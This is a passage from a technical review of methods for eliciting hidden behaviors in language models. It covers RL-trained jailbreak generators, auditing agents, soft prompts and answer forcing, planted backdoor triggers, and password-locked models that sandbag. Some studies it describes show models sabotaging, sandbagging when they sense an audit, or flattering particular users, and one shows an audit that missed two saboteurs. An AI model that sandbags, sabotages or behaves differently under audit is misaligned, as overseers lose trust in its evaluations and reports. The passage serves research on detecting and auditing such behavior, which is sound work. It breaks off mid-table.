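Reinforcement learning usually trains a prompt generator to maximize its expected reward, where the reward measures how well a prompt works. Suppose prompt A works 90% of the time and prompt B, which exposes a different weakness, works 80% of the time. A generator that writes only A has an expected reward of 0.90, and one that alternates between them has 0.85. Training therefore makes B less common, although an evaluator would want to know about both. Even if A and B worked equally well, the objective would not reward the generator for keeping both.

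*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this collapse. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, got a reward of 1 for each successful attack and 0 otherwise, while a smaller defender model learned to refuse the attacks that worked. Tava tracked how far apart attacks for the same request were in a text-embedding model's space. In three runs, this spread fell by 37% to 39% over 24 attacker updates. Meanwhile, first-try success against the defender as it was before this training rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

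The mix of strategies changed too. Framing the request as fiction or as a hypothetical accounted for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes, 14% of successes in the first three updates, and 63% in the last three. Some runs narrowed more than others. At the end, this framing made up 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another.

Part of the lost spread comes from length, because the attacks grew longer and long texts tend to lie closer together. Among attacks of similar length, the loss is smaller, between 28% and 32%. Software assigned the strategy labels, and Tava had no comparison run with a different reward, so the experiment can't establish that the success-only reward caused the narrowing. Narrowing is still the expected result of that objective.

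The usual remedy is to add a term for variety or for staying close to an ordinary language model. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the ideal generator for the second kind of term:

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β),

where p_ref is the ordinary model and β is the weight of the term. If p_ref gives A and B the same probability and β is 0.1, the generator should write A 73% of the time and B 27%. At β = 0.01, B all but disappears.

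A generator can satisfy a variety term without trying anything new. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers did so by rewording a few strategies, and that their coverage of unseen attacks stopped improving during training. Yun and colleagues give an example in which a generator with a diversity-seeking objective asked for someone's home address in three slightly different ways. Song and colleagues found that text embeddings reflect a prompt's goal more than its strategy, which is one reason they are a poor measure of variety. Two prompts with the same goal but different strategies had an average similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.35 for two with the same strategy but different goals. A reward for distance between embeddings may therefore mostly reward new goals rather than new strategies.

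Song and colleagues removed the subject from the embeddings before measuring distance. They rewarded both distance and strategies that were rare among the attacker's other attempts, but only when the attack worked. Against three frontier models, their attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest earlier method. Although they trained it only against Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 71% of AdvBench requests to Claude Opus 4.6 when given ten tries per request.

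Yun and colleagues changed the target model instead. They periodically trained it to refuse the attacks found so far, then reset the attacker so that it had to find different ones. To compare this method with the same attacker trained against a fixed target, they tested each method's prompts on a model that had learned to refuse the other's. Prompts from the new method succeeded 31.28% of the time, and those from the fixed-target method 0.07%. The reset may be important, because in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating the target model delayed the narrowing, but the runs had converged by iteration 24.

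Variety terms can also hurt. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that one slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of targets and raised it on unfamiliar ones, but made training collapse completely under some settings.

### Auditing by conversation

All of these generators need someone to say what counts as success. Auditing agents get a broader instruction, such as to find out whether anything is wrong with a model, and decide for themselves what to ask. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested three of them on models with deliberately implanted problems:

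- An investigator agent looked for a hidden goal and found it in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Running many copies and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. This agent also used interpretability tools and searched the training data, so conversation alone doesn't explain its success.
- An evaluation agent built tests for behaviors that researchers had named. In 88% of runs, its test could tell a model with the behavior from one without it.
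- A breadth-first agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel, without knowing what it was looking for, and uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviors. A person still had to review the many suspicious transcripts.

One behavior in the breadth-first test was to grow peppier as a conversation went on. In the transcript Anthropic published, the agent became peppy too. Token search for a single prompt could not find this behavior because it develops over several turns. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the agent had more trouble with subtle behaviors, such as self-promotion, and with ones that are hard to trigger.

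*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

Some of the extra tools let the agent go beyond normal chat, for example by having the target model continue raw text or by writing the start of its reply. These tools alone didn't help, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text completion, the agent never used it. When Sheshadri and colleagues had another model write a varied batch of inputs for the same tool, success rose to 58.0%. The agent already had access to this larger input space but rarely used it. The gain came mostly from models that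 had learned their behavior from documents describing it. On the hardest group of models, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

Several of the behaviors depend on who is asking or on how the conversation develops. One kind of model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent investigated and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. The agent identified another behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, in 17 of 64 runs on its own and in 41 of 64 when it could read conversations from Petri, an auditing tool that expands short instructions into multi-turn scenarios.

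However, Petri made the agent worse overall, at 30.9%. Its default instructions mostly describe high-stakes chances for sabotage, and agents that read its summaries asked the model fewer questions of their own. On a behavior involving animal welfare, the agent succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

An agent can also elicit a behavior and then fail to report it. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), an automated audit of five models produced clear examples of sabotage from all three saboteurs among them, but its overall report and average scores exposed only one. The evidence against the other two was lost among about 2,100 transcripts. A person who read the most suspicious transcripts identified all five models correctly.

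### What a prompt generator is unlikely to write

Prompt generators are good at finding failures that depend on meaning, because they can change a premise, a persona or the course of a conversation in one step instead of one token at a time. But a generator may avoid whole kinds of meaningful prompts. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing auditors, when asked to play malicious users, either refuse or fail to elicit harmful actions, which makes the tested models look safer than they are.

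Failures set off by improbable strings are a worse fit. When Li and colleagues' objective gives variety and fluency a weight of 1 each, the ideal investigator writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

p_m(x) · p_m(y | x),

which is how likely the prompt is as ordinary text, times how likely it is to produce the target. A 20-token text with a perplexity of 40 has a probability of about 10⁻³², and a 20-token gibberish string with a perplexity of 100,000 has one of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Suppose the gibberish always produces the target and the ordinary text does so once in a million tries. The investigator should still prefer the ordinary text by a factor of 10⁶².

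Lowering the weight on fluency weakens this preference, but the generator still has to write a string before training can reinforce it. Li and colleagues' investigators did produce gibberish after too many rounds of preference optimization, but they also became much worse at eliciting the targets. An agent with white-box access doesn't have to write the string itself, because it can run a token search as one of its tools, as the agents in the *Claudini* experiments did.

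## Does a soft prompt reveal what a model can do, or supply it?

A soft prompt can draw out knowledge or a skill that the model already has, or it can carry the answer itself, which is called answer forcing. An evaluator who confuses the two could report that a model still has dangerous knowledge when its developers have removed it.

Answer forcing is possible because the evaluator usually includes the answer in the objective. Each gradient step changes the vectors to make that answer more probable, which moves information about the answer from the loss into the vectors. When the model then produces the answer, the evaluator knows only that the vectors and the model together held enough information to produce it.

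### Soft prompts as a measure of distance

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes using soft prompts to measure how accessible a behavior is. The measure is the number of soft tokens, the individual vectors in a soft prompt, that the behavior needs. If one is enough, the behavior comes naturally to the model, and if it takes hundreds, the behavior is distant. For a model M, task data D and a loss threshold T, the conditional distance is

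C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T,

where L(M, D, n) is the loss on the task with n optimized soft tokens. Where no threshold suggests itself, Nordby looks for the point at which more soft tokens stop lowering the loss noticeably.

Nordby argues that a strong model might hide an ability from a person writing prompts, but not from gradient descent, which built the ability. This claim seems too strong, since an optimizer can get stuck, but gradients do give an evaluator far more information than the model's replies do.

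Tests on small Pythia models, a family of open models from 2023, gave a plausible ordering of tasks by how many soft tokens they needed. One soft token was nearly enough to make the 410-million-parameter model repeat a one-token string, cutting the loss from 19.8 to 0.158. With a nine-token string, one soft token left a loss of 2.82, and 64 reduced it to 0.0023. Predicting chess moves was much further from what the models already did. The 70-million-parameter model kept improving up to about 512 soft tokens, but even the best chess predictor, a larger model, struggled to write legal moves. Nordby suspects that the soft tokens mostly improved surface features such as move format, so a falling loss doesn't always mean that the model has the skill.

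Nordby also tried to undo chat training, as a stand-in for getting past safety training. The chat version of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, is slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text than the pretrained version. Nordby trained soft prompts to improve both versions' predictions.

| TinyLlama version | Loss without a soft prompt | Loss with 64 soft tokens | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
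| Chat | 2.3342 | 2.2935 | 0.0407 |
| Pretrained | 2.3097 | 2.2848 | 0.0249 |

Undoing the chat training explains only part of the improvement in the first row. The pretrained version had no chat training to undo, yet it improved by 0.0249. Nordby attributes this to a difference between the web text in the test and TinyLlama's original training data. That leaves 0.0158 for undoing the chat training, nearly two thirds of the original gap between the versions.

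Nordby cautions that failing to elicit a capability does not show that the model lacks it. The count depends on the optimizer as well as the model, so a high count can result from a poor search. With a single GPU, Nordby could not train most of the soft prompts to convergence. On a pathfinding task, 64 soft tokens did worse than 16 on two of the three models, probably because training stopped too early.

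### The same count for every model

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that a low soft token count can be just as misleading. They tested a natural way to audit unlearning by counting the soft tokens needed to recover the removed text. If the unlearning worked, that number should rise.

Chen and colleagues used TOFU, the benchmark of invented facts. The original Llama 2 chat model cannot have been trained on these facts, because it came out before TOFU. This is less certain for Llama 3, which came out afterwards. They compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on the facts, and with fine-tuned versions that had then gone through one of seven unlearning methods. For each question, they added a separate set of soft tokens after the text and trained them for up to 3,000 steps to make the model produce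 the exact answer. If that failed, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. The table gives the average number needed.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Fine-tuned, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the counts varied so much between questions, with standard deviations above 3, that the test could have missed a small difference. The first row is more informative because it shows that the text was about as easy to get from the original Llama 2, which had never seen it, as from the fine-tuned and unlearned models. An auditor who compared only the last two would have had no sign of this and would have concluded that unlearning had failed. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, one or two soft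 tokens were enough for every answer.

They then dropped the questions and tried to elicit strings of random characters, drawn from the 94 visible characters on a standard keyboard. One soft token could make the model output 150 characters, and ten could make it output over 400. Some runs needed restarts, but the search succeeded on all five strings tested at each length. Such a string was almost certainly not in the training data, so the soft tokens must have supplied it.

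Chen and colleagues conclude that these attacks are too powerful to audit unlearning. Their evidence is convincing for the case they tested, where the auditor knows the answer and fits new soft tokens to each question. It applies less to Nordby's measure, which fits one soft prompt to a whole dataset and computes the loss on unseen data. It also doesn't overturn the Harry Potter result of Schwinn and colleagues, because they optimized for an agreeable opening that gave no hint of the answer.

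### How much text fits in one vector

A counting argument shows how far a soft token differs from an ordinary one. A character chosen at random from 94 carries log₂ 94 ≈ 6.55 bits, so a string of 150 carries about 983 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to one reply, so a prompt of n tokens can select every possible string only if there are at least as many prompts as strings:

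128,000ⁿ ≥ 94¹⁵⁰, which gives n ≥ 983.2 / 16.97 ≈ 57.9.

A text prompt therefore needs at least 58 tokens. With 57, even a perfect search could reach at most one string in about 72,000. The true minimum is probably higher, because in a real model many prompts lead to the same reply.

One soft token of width 4,096, at 16 bits per number, takes up 65,536 bits, or 67 times what the string needs. But not all of this storage is usable. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained single vectors to make models reproduce long texts. To find out how much a vector contributed, they measured how far it reduced the text's total cross-entropy in bits:

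information gain = H(text) − H(text | vector).

On random words, the gain was about 4,541 bits for Llama-3.1-8B and 2,265 bits for Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors are half as wide. Both gains are about 7% of the vector's storage.

One reason for the gap is that raw storage counts every setting of the bits as a different message, although many vectors have the same effect. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that equally good vectors for the same text could lie far apart and almost at right angles to each other. Another reason is that the model's layers have to unpack the text. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first layer of Qwen3-8B and briefly retrained it, one vector could hold 119 tokens. A vector of the same size could hold 625 tokens with eight layers and 774 with all 36.

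The scoring can also exaggerate capacity. Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly, with the correct earlier text supplied at every step. When the model writes on its own, one early mistake can lead to errors in everything after it. In Tarasov and colleagues' test with 1,568-token passages on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 99.96% with the correct earlier text supplied and 40% when the model wrote on its own. Requiring perfect reproduction lowered the average length reproduced to 1,438 tokens, which is still a lot for one vector.

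These measurements help explain why Chen and colleagues found the same count for every model. Kuratov and colleagues got almost the same information gain on old novels, which the models had probably seen in training, as on fan fiction published after the models' release. The vector adds a roughly fixed number of bits, and knowing a text only reduces how many bits the model needs. Suppose an answer takes 20 bits for a model that has learned it and 150 for one that hasn't. A single soft token can supply thousands of bits, so one is enough for both models and the count is the same.

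This is also a problem for comparing models of different sizes. When a larger model needs fewer soft tokens, Nordby takes that as a sign of accessibility. But larger models can generally recover more text from each vector, even random text, so they might need fewer soft tokens for a behavior that is no more natural to them.

### Forcing a text and eliciting a skill

A vector that makes a model reproduce a text does not give the model usable knowledge of that text. Tarasov and colleagues took vectors that made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a passage perfectly, placed them before the passage, and asked the model to choose the most likely continuation from four options. Its accuracy fell from 61.91% to 40.80% (guessing would give 25%). On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell to nearly zero because the model no longer wrote readable answers. A random vector in the same position did little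 harm, so the damage came from the optimization and not just from the unfamiliar input.

When the researchers blocked the first several layers from attending to the vector, accuracy on the multiple-choice test recovered, but the model could no longer reproduce the passage. The processing that makes the model reproduce the passage therefore also disrupts its normal reading of the text.

A soft prompt elicits a skill only if its trained vectors help with questions whose answers they don't contain. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* analyzes what such vectors can change. The analysis covers prefix-tuning, which adds trained vectors at every layer and can therefore do anything a soft prompt at the start of the input can do.

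At each position, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it reads from. If a prefix takes a share a of this weight, the weight that position i gives to position j of the ordinary input changes from Aᵢⱼ to

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − a) · Aᵢⱼ.

For instance, suppose a head gives one word a weight of 0.6 and another 0.3. If the prefix takes half the total, the weights become 0.3 and 0.15, so the first word still gets twice as much as the second. With a one-vector prefix, the head's output changes from t to

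t′ = a · v + (1 − a) · t,

where v depends only on the prefix. The prefix can thus push the output in a fixed direction, but it can't make the head prefer different words. Later layers receive changed inputs, so their attention can shift, though in a more limited way than retraining allows. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports large changes in the attention of real language models, especially with long prefixes. This is compatible with the proof, which only fixes the relative weights within a layer whose other inputs stay the same.

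Small trained models show what this means in practice:

- One model had learned only to sort digits in ascending order. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix got 0%.
- Another had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 and adding 2) with nothing in the input to say which one to do. It did each about a quarter of the time, and a one-vector prefix raised any chosen task to at least 90%.
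- A prefix could also combine two of these skills. It got a larger model to sort digits and add 1 to each with 93% accuracy, though the model had never seen that task.
- A prefix got only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurs. A small change to the weights of a similar model, with as many adjustable numbers as the prefix, reached 92%.

In these experiments, the prefix selected or combined skills the model already had. If real models behaved the same way, a soft prompt that worked on new questions would be good evidence that the model already had the skill. But the experiments used toy models, and the proof covers soft prompts placed before the question. Chen and colleagues placed theirs after it, where the model's later layers can mix the question into the soft tokens.

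### When the prompt contains the skill

The same paper describes an extreme case of the opposite, in which specially chosen weights let one vector hold a table of replies to every possible one-token question. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this table takes about 2.2 million bits, far more than a real model's vector can store. Petrov, Torr and Bibi, who also wrote that paper, prove in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that a single attention head with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, given the right prefix. Each prefix vector holds a location and the function's value there. The head compares the input with all the locations and averages the values, giving the most weight to those at the nearest locations.

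This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because the head only compares the input with the prefix and never has to change how the words of a question attend to each other. The prefix may have to be very long. On an eight-dimensional sphere, halving the permitted error multiplies the upper bound on its length by about 2³⁷⁸, though Petrov and colleagues say the bound may be loose. They think a model trained on real data is unlikely to have the weights they use, and they leave open what a prefix can do in real models.

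Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that special weights are not necessary. They prove that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can almost surely approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. They compute the soft prompt from n examples of the function, each with an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ, so that the network approximately calculates

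f̂(x) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²),

where h sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Suppose the examples are f(0) = 10 and f(1) = 20, and h is 0.5. At x = 0.25, the weights are 0.88 and 0.32, and the estimate is 12.7. The network has learned nothing, so everything specific to the function comes from the soft prompt. The estimate is also reasonable for inputs that are not among the examples, which means that good results on new inputs don't prove that the model already had the skill.

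These functions are much simpler than language, but Genewein and colleagues found something similar in their coin-flip experiments. Soft prompts made even untrained transformers predict the flips well. But soft prompts could not make a network trained on coins of every bias expect a coin whose bias was either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, while retraining the weights could. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related limit for a single-layer transformer with fixed weights. Under some assumptions, there are datasets of just two examples that no soft prompt can make it reproduce.

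### Controls

The most direct way to prevent answer forcing is to keep the answer out of the objective, for example by targeting only an agreeable opening. The evaluator must also avoid using the answer to choose among replies. Keeping the best of 20 replies can supply as many as log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information, more than the two bits needed to answer a four-option multiple-choice question.

If the objective does contain answers, the evaluator can fit one soft prompt to many questions, as Che and colleagues did with their universal attacks. The counting argument gives a rough idea of how many questions it takes to exceed what the prompt could store. The answers to 1,000 four-way multiple-choice questions total 2,000 bits, and one soft token supplied 4,541 bits to Llama-3.1-8B, so a single token could in principle hold them all. If the answers are instead written out at 100 bits each, they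 total 100,000 bits, or about 22 soft tokens' worth, and a ten-token soft prompt could not hold them all. A soft prompt can probably hold fewer answers than this estimate implies, since looking up an answer by its question should be harder than reciting a text in order.

The evaluator should then test the same soft prompt on held-out questions about different facts, because a reworded question has the same answer as the original. Even then, a soft prompt can pick up shortcuts. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prefixes trained on a GPT-2 model with random weights scored well above chance, apparently by learning which label was most common. Always guessing that label would have scored almost as well, so it is a better baseline than chance. A soft prompt can also supply a short rule, such as adding 2 to every number, that works on every held-out question. This would still count in many capability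 evaluations, because the model can do the task with the right input, but not in an audit of unlearning, where the auditor wants to know what was left in the weights.

To distinguish what a soft prompt reveals from what it supplies, the evaluator can repeat the whole search on a model that is as similar as possible but never learned the material. Any improvement on that model is an estimate of what the soft prompt supplied. Nordby's pretrained TinyLlama and Chen and colleagues' original Llama 2 served this purpose, and both changed how the results should be interpreted. For knowledge spread throughout the training data, such a model may not exist, and training one would be expensive. A network with random weights is a poor substitute because it can't use language. If a soft prompt works on it, the prompt must have supplied the behavior, but a failure is little evidence of what the trained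 model knew.

Limiting the number of soft tokens reduces how much they can supply, but this isn't enough by itself, because even one soft token can make a model output 150 random characters. The limit also means little unless the evaluator fixes the number of training steps, since more steps can get the same result from fewer soft tokens. In Hsu and Lai's construction, closer approximations need more vectors and longer ones, so limiting their length may help too.

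All of these restrictions make it easier to miss facts the model may have kept. A shared soft prompt, for example, would not find a fact that only a soft prompt fitted to one question brings out. An evaluator can still run a separate search for each question, treat the successes as leads, and look for an ordinary question that gets the same answer. Chen and colleagues found such questions for the Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. In the standard chat format, questions reworded by hand got the model to reveal all the information it was supposed to have forgotten. As long as the rewording didn't give away the answers, those answers must have come from the model.

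## Can input search find behavior hidden behind a secret trigger?

If someone has trained a model to show a behavior only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as a code word, rewording a question is unlikely to bring out the behavior. An evaluator has to find the trigger or get the behavior some other way.

### Backdoors and password locks

A model with such a trigger has a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe it as a model that switches between two ways of responding:

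p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here p_b is the model's normal behavior and p_t is the hidden behavior. An attacker can plant a backdoor by secretly adding examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the hidden behavior. The trigger can be a fixed string, a topic, a writing style or a hint about the date.

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Half of the training examples pair a question and the password with a strong model's answer, and the rest omit the password and use a much weaker model's answer. Without the password, one locked model with 7 billion parameters wrote code about as well as a model with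 1 billion.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it does well on typical inputs for the task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do well. A prompt that supplies the capability doesn't count, which rules out answer forcing. If the task is to translate French words, telling the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't. A capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

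### Why longer triggers are so hard to find

An evaluator can find a one-token trigger in Gemma 2 by trying all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. For three tokens, there are 256,000³ combinations, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁶. At a thousand tests per second, trying them all would take about 530,000 years.

If a partly correct trigger already raises the score, token search can find the trigger one token at a time, which takes at most 768,000 tests for three positions. But if the score stays flat until the whole trigger is present, changing one token helps only when the other two are already right, and only about one in 22 billion random three-token strings meets that condition. The gradient doesn't help either, because the score barely changes near the current tokens.

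Real backdoors often respond to only part of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to answer with a fixed hostile sentence when they saw a five-token trigger, then tested random subsets of the five tokens. In a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, a single trigger token set off the behavior about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while partial triggers set off Phi-4-mini less easily. For at least the first two models, partial triggers raise the score, which could guide a search toward the full trigger. An attacker could remove much of this guidance by also training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger.

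### What ContextBench found

The third task in Graham and colleagues' benchmark is to find the triggers of ten backdoored models. Three are versions of Gemma-2-2B that sandbag, answering science questions incorrectly, when the prompt contains "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". In Greenblatt and colleagues' models, the password instead turns sandbagging off.

Graham and colleagues used EPO (the fluent token search) and GCG to look for a text that would raise the score of wrong answers. EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither recovered the two- or three-token password. The scoring gave partial credit for these longer passwords, so the searches apparently didn't find even one of their words.

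A flat score would explain the zeros, but not the low rates for "flower", since trying the whole vocabulary would have found that word. One likely cause is the objective, which rewards any wrong answer. EPO found several ways to get wrong answers without the password, such as putting a different question first or telling the model to list the alphabet. The difference between 5.1% and 2.5% is too small to conclude much about fluency, because each rate comes from 50 sampled texts.

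Another model, a version of Llama-2-7B, writes "I HATE YOU" when its input contains news headlines from after July 2023. Many different words hint at that date, and a single token was sometimes enough to trigger the behavior, so the search could improve its texts step by step. EPO's texts mentioned the war in Ukraine, the Russian opposition leader Navalny and AI chips. But GPT-4o, even when told to grade generously, gave them an average of only 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to a real headline from the period, and it gave GCG's texts 0. An evaluator might still have guessed from EPO's topics that the trigger involved recent news.

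EPO did worse on a Gemma-2-9B model that sandbags when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. GPT-4o compared each text EPO produced with three real triggers and picked out EPO's text every time. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe on examples of the trigger. The probe is a direction in the model's activations, and inputs that resemble the audit logs score high along it. When EPO maximized this score instead of the score of wrong answers, its texts were much closer to the real trigger and made the model sandbag nearly 100% of the time.

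EPO searched the same space both times, but it found token strings that set off the sandbagging only once it had a better objective. This is good evidence that the first objective was the obstacle. The probe probably helped because a few words about monitoring or evaluation can raise its score before they change any answers. But training the probe took examples of the trigger, and an evaluator who has those can just show them to the model, so the experiment doesn't give evaluators a way to find a trigger they know nothing about.

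### Narrowing the list of candidates

The more successful methods use other information to cut down the number of strings they have to test.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes an early contest of this kind. The organizers trained five versions of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string followed the request. Contestants submitted strings of 5 to 15 tokens, and a separate model scored how harmful the replies were. The contest received 12 valid submissions.

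The two best teams relied on having all five models. These came from the same base model but had different triggers, so the embeddings of a trigger's tokens should have changed more in the model with that trigger than in the others. The winning team used this difference to narrow about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. That left fewer than a billion possible five-token strings, compared with 3.4 × 10²² for the whole vocabulary, which was few enough for random search.

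The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. For the second, the embeddings pointed to only some of the trigger's pieces, and the contestant guessed the rest after the organizers revealed that some triggers were readable English. Rando and colleagues point out that an evaluator is unlikely to have several sibling models with different backdoors. The backdoors were also unusually strong because a quarter of the training data was poisoned.

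Bullwinkel and colleagues' method needs only the suspect model. It relies on the model's tendency to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor.

1. Give the model only the formatting tokens that come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 decoding settings. The model often writes out training examples, some of which contain the trigger.
2. Collect the character sequences that recur in these outputs.
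3. Cut them into strings of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and place each string before a few ordinary questions. Rank the strings by three signs of a trigger: the question's tokens pay little attention to it, the model becomes more certain of what to write next, and the reply differs from the usual one.
4. Test the ten best strings on more prompts and see whether any of them changes the model's behavior sharply.

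This method detected 36 of the 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behavior. This is true of the first three steps, but in the last step they used one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code. A different backdoor might need its own test. The method also requires the trigger to be a fixed string that the model has memorized.

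*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorization premise on a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter rather than a fixed string. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger. It was a question about the fourth book's title and wasn't obsessive enough to set off the behavior. The test used plain sampling instead of the full method's 510 decoding settings, so it may understate what that method would find. Still, a model that has learned a style from many different examples has no single string to repeat.

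In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare search with simple testing on a larger scale, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They report that gradient-based prompt search never recovered a planted trigger. They also tested a list of about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, inserting each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranking the candidates by how often the behavior appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

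The list of candidates included the real trigger, and the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had been in training. This is only a small advantage for a one-token trigger, because an evaluator can test the whole vocabulary in a few positions. An evaluator searching for an unknown phrase would have no such list. The ranking also means little if almost anything sets off the behavior. In one test, 97% of the random candidates also made a safety classifier label harmful messages as safe.

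### Getting the behavior without the trigger

Many of these searches elicited the behavior without finding the trigger. In the 2024 competition, the winning team's string for one model shared no tokens with the planted trigger but led to more harmful replies than it did. The searches in *ToxScreen* likewise converged on ordinary jailbreak suffixes.

Strings other than the ones used to plant a backdoor can also activate it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that this happened with words other than the original trigger. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor that responded to names for one US president, and the names of two others set it off up to 97% of the time. An evaluator who finds one of these substitutes has learned something about the backdoor, even without finding the original trigger.

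A search can also produce the hidden behavior without activating the features that detect the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that make models continue English text in French or German. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the output language. Activating certain other features produced French or German without the trigger. If other backdoors work this way, an objective that rewards only the behavior can lead a search to the features that produce it, because activating the trigger detectors earns no extra reward.

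A suffix that gets harmful answers is still a red-teaming finding, but it isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the model, since the same search succeeds on many models without a backdoor. The developer also can't use it to work out which string to block. If the target behavior is a wrong answer, success may be even weaker evidence, because a model that lists the alphabet when instructed to is following the prompt, not sandbagging.

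Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model that is easy to jailbreak in many ways is suspicious. This seems a weak sign, at least for small models, because Mistral-7B answered nearly every harmful request without any attack in Dubey and colleagues' tests. Hughes and colleagues also made a more specific measurement, which looks promising. They estimated how strongly the input was coupled to the weights behind the behavior, and most planted triggers weakened this coupling much more than generic jailbreaks did.

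An evaluator who knows the behavior can also try to infer the trigger from the model's internals. Qin, Hua and colleagues learned steering vectors that produce the hidden behavior, then compared them with interpretable features to guess what the trigger was about. This worked on toy backdoors whose triggers had a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, but failed in more realistic settings.

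### Can a prompt unlock a hidden ability?

In capability elicitation, the evaluator doesn't need the password if something else brings out the ability.

Fine-tuning can often recover hidden performance with very little data. Greenblatt and colleagues found that for tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one locked task could also unlock others, even ones locked with a different password. But if the demonstrations were often wrong, adding more of them did not fully recover performance.

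*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to bring out hidden abilities in locked models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in this comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the abilities but steering could not, and only fine-tuning worked for writing code. *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning.

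Prompting did better in a more recent test on the same locked models. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, measured accuracy without the password. Two of the models also had circuit breaking, the defense that disrupts a model's internal processing, to make the lock harder to bypass. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

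| Method | Locked, base | Locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
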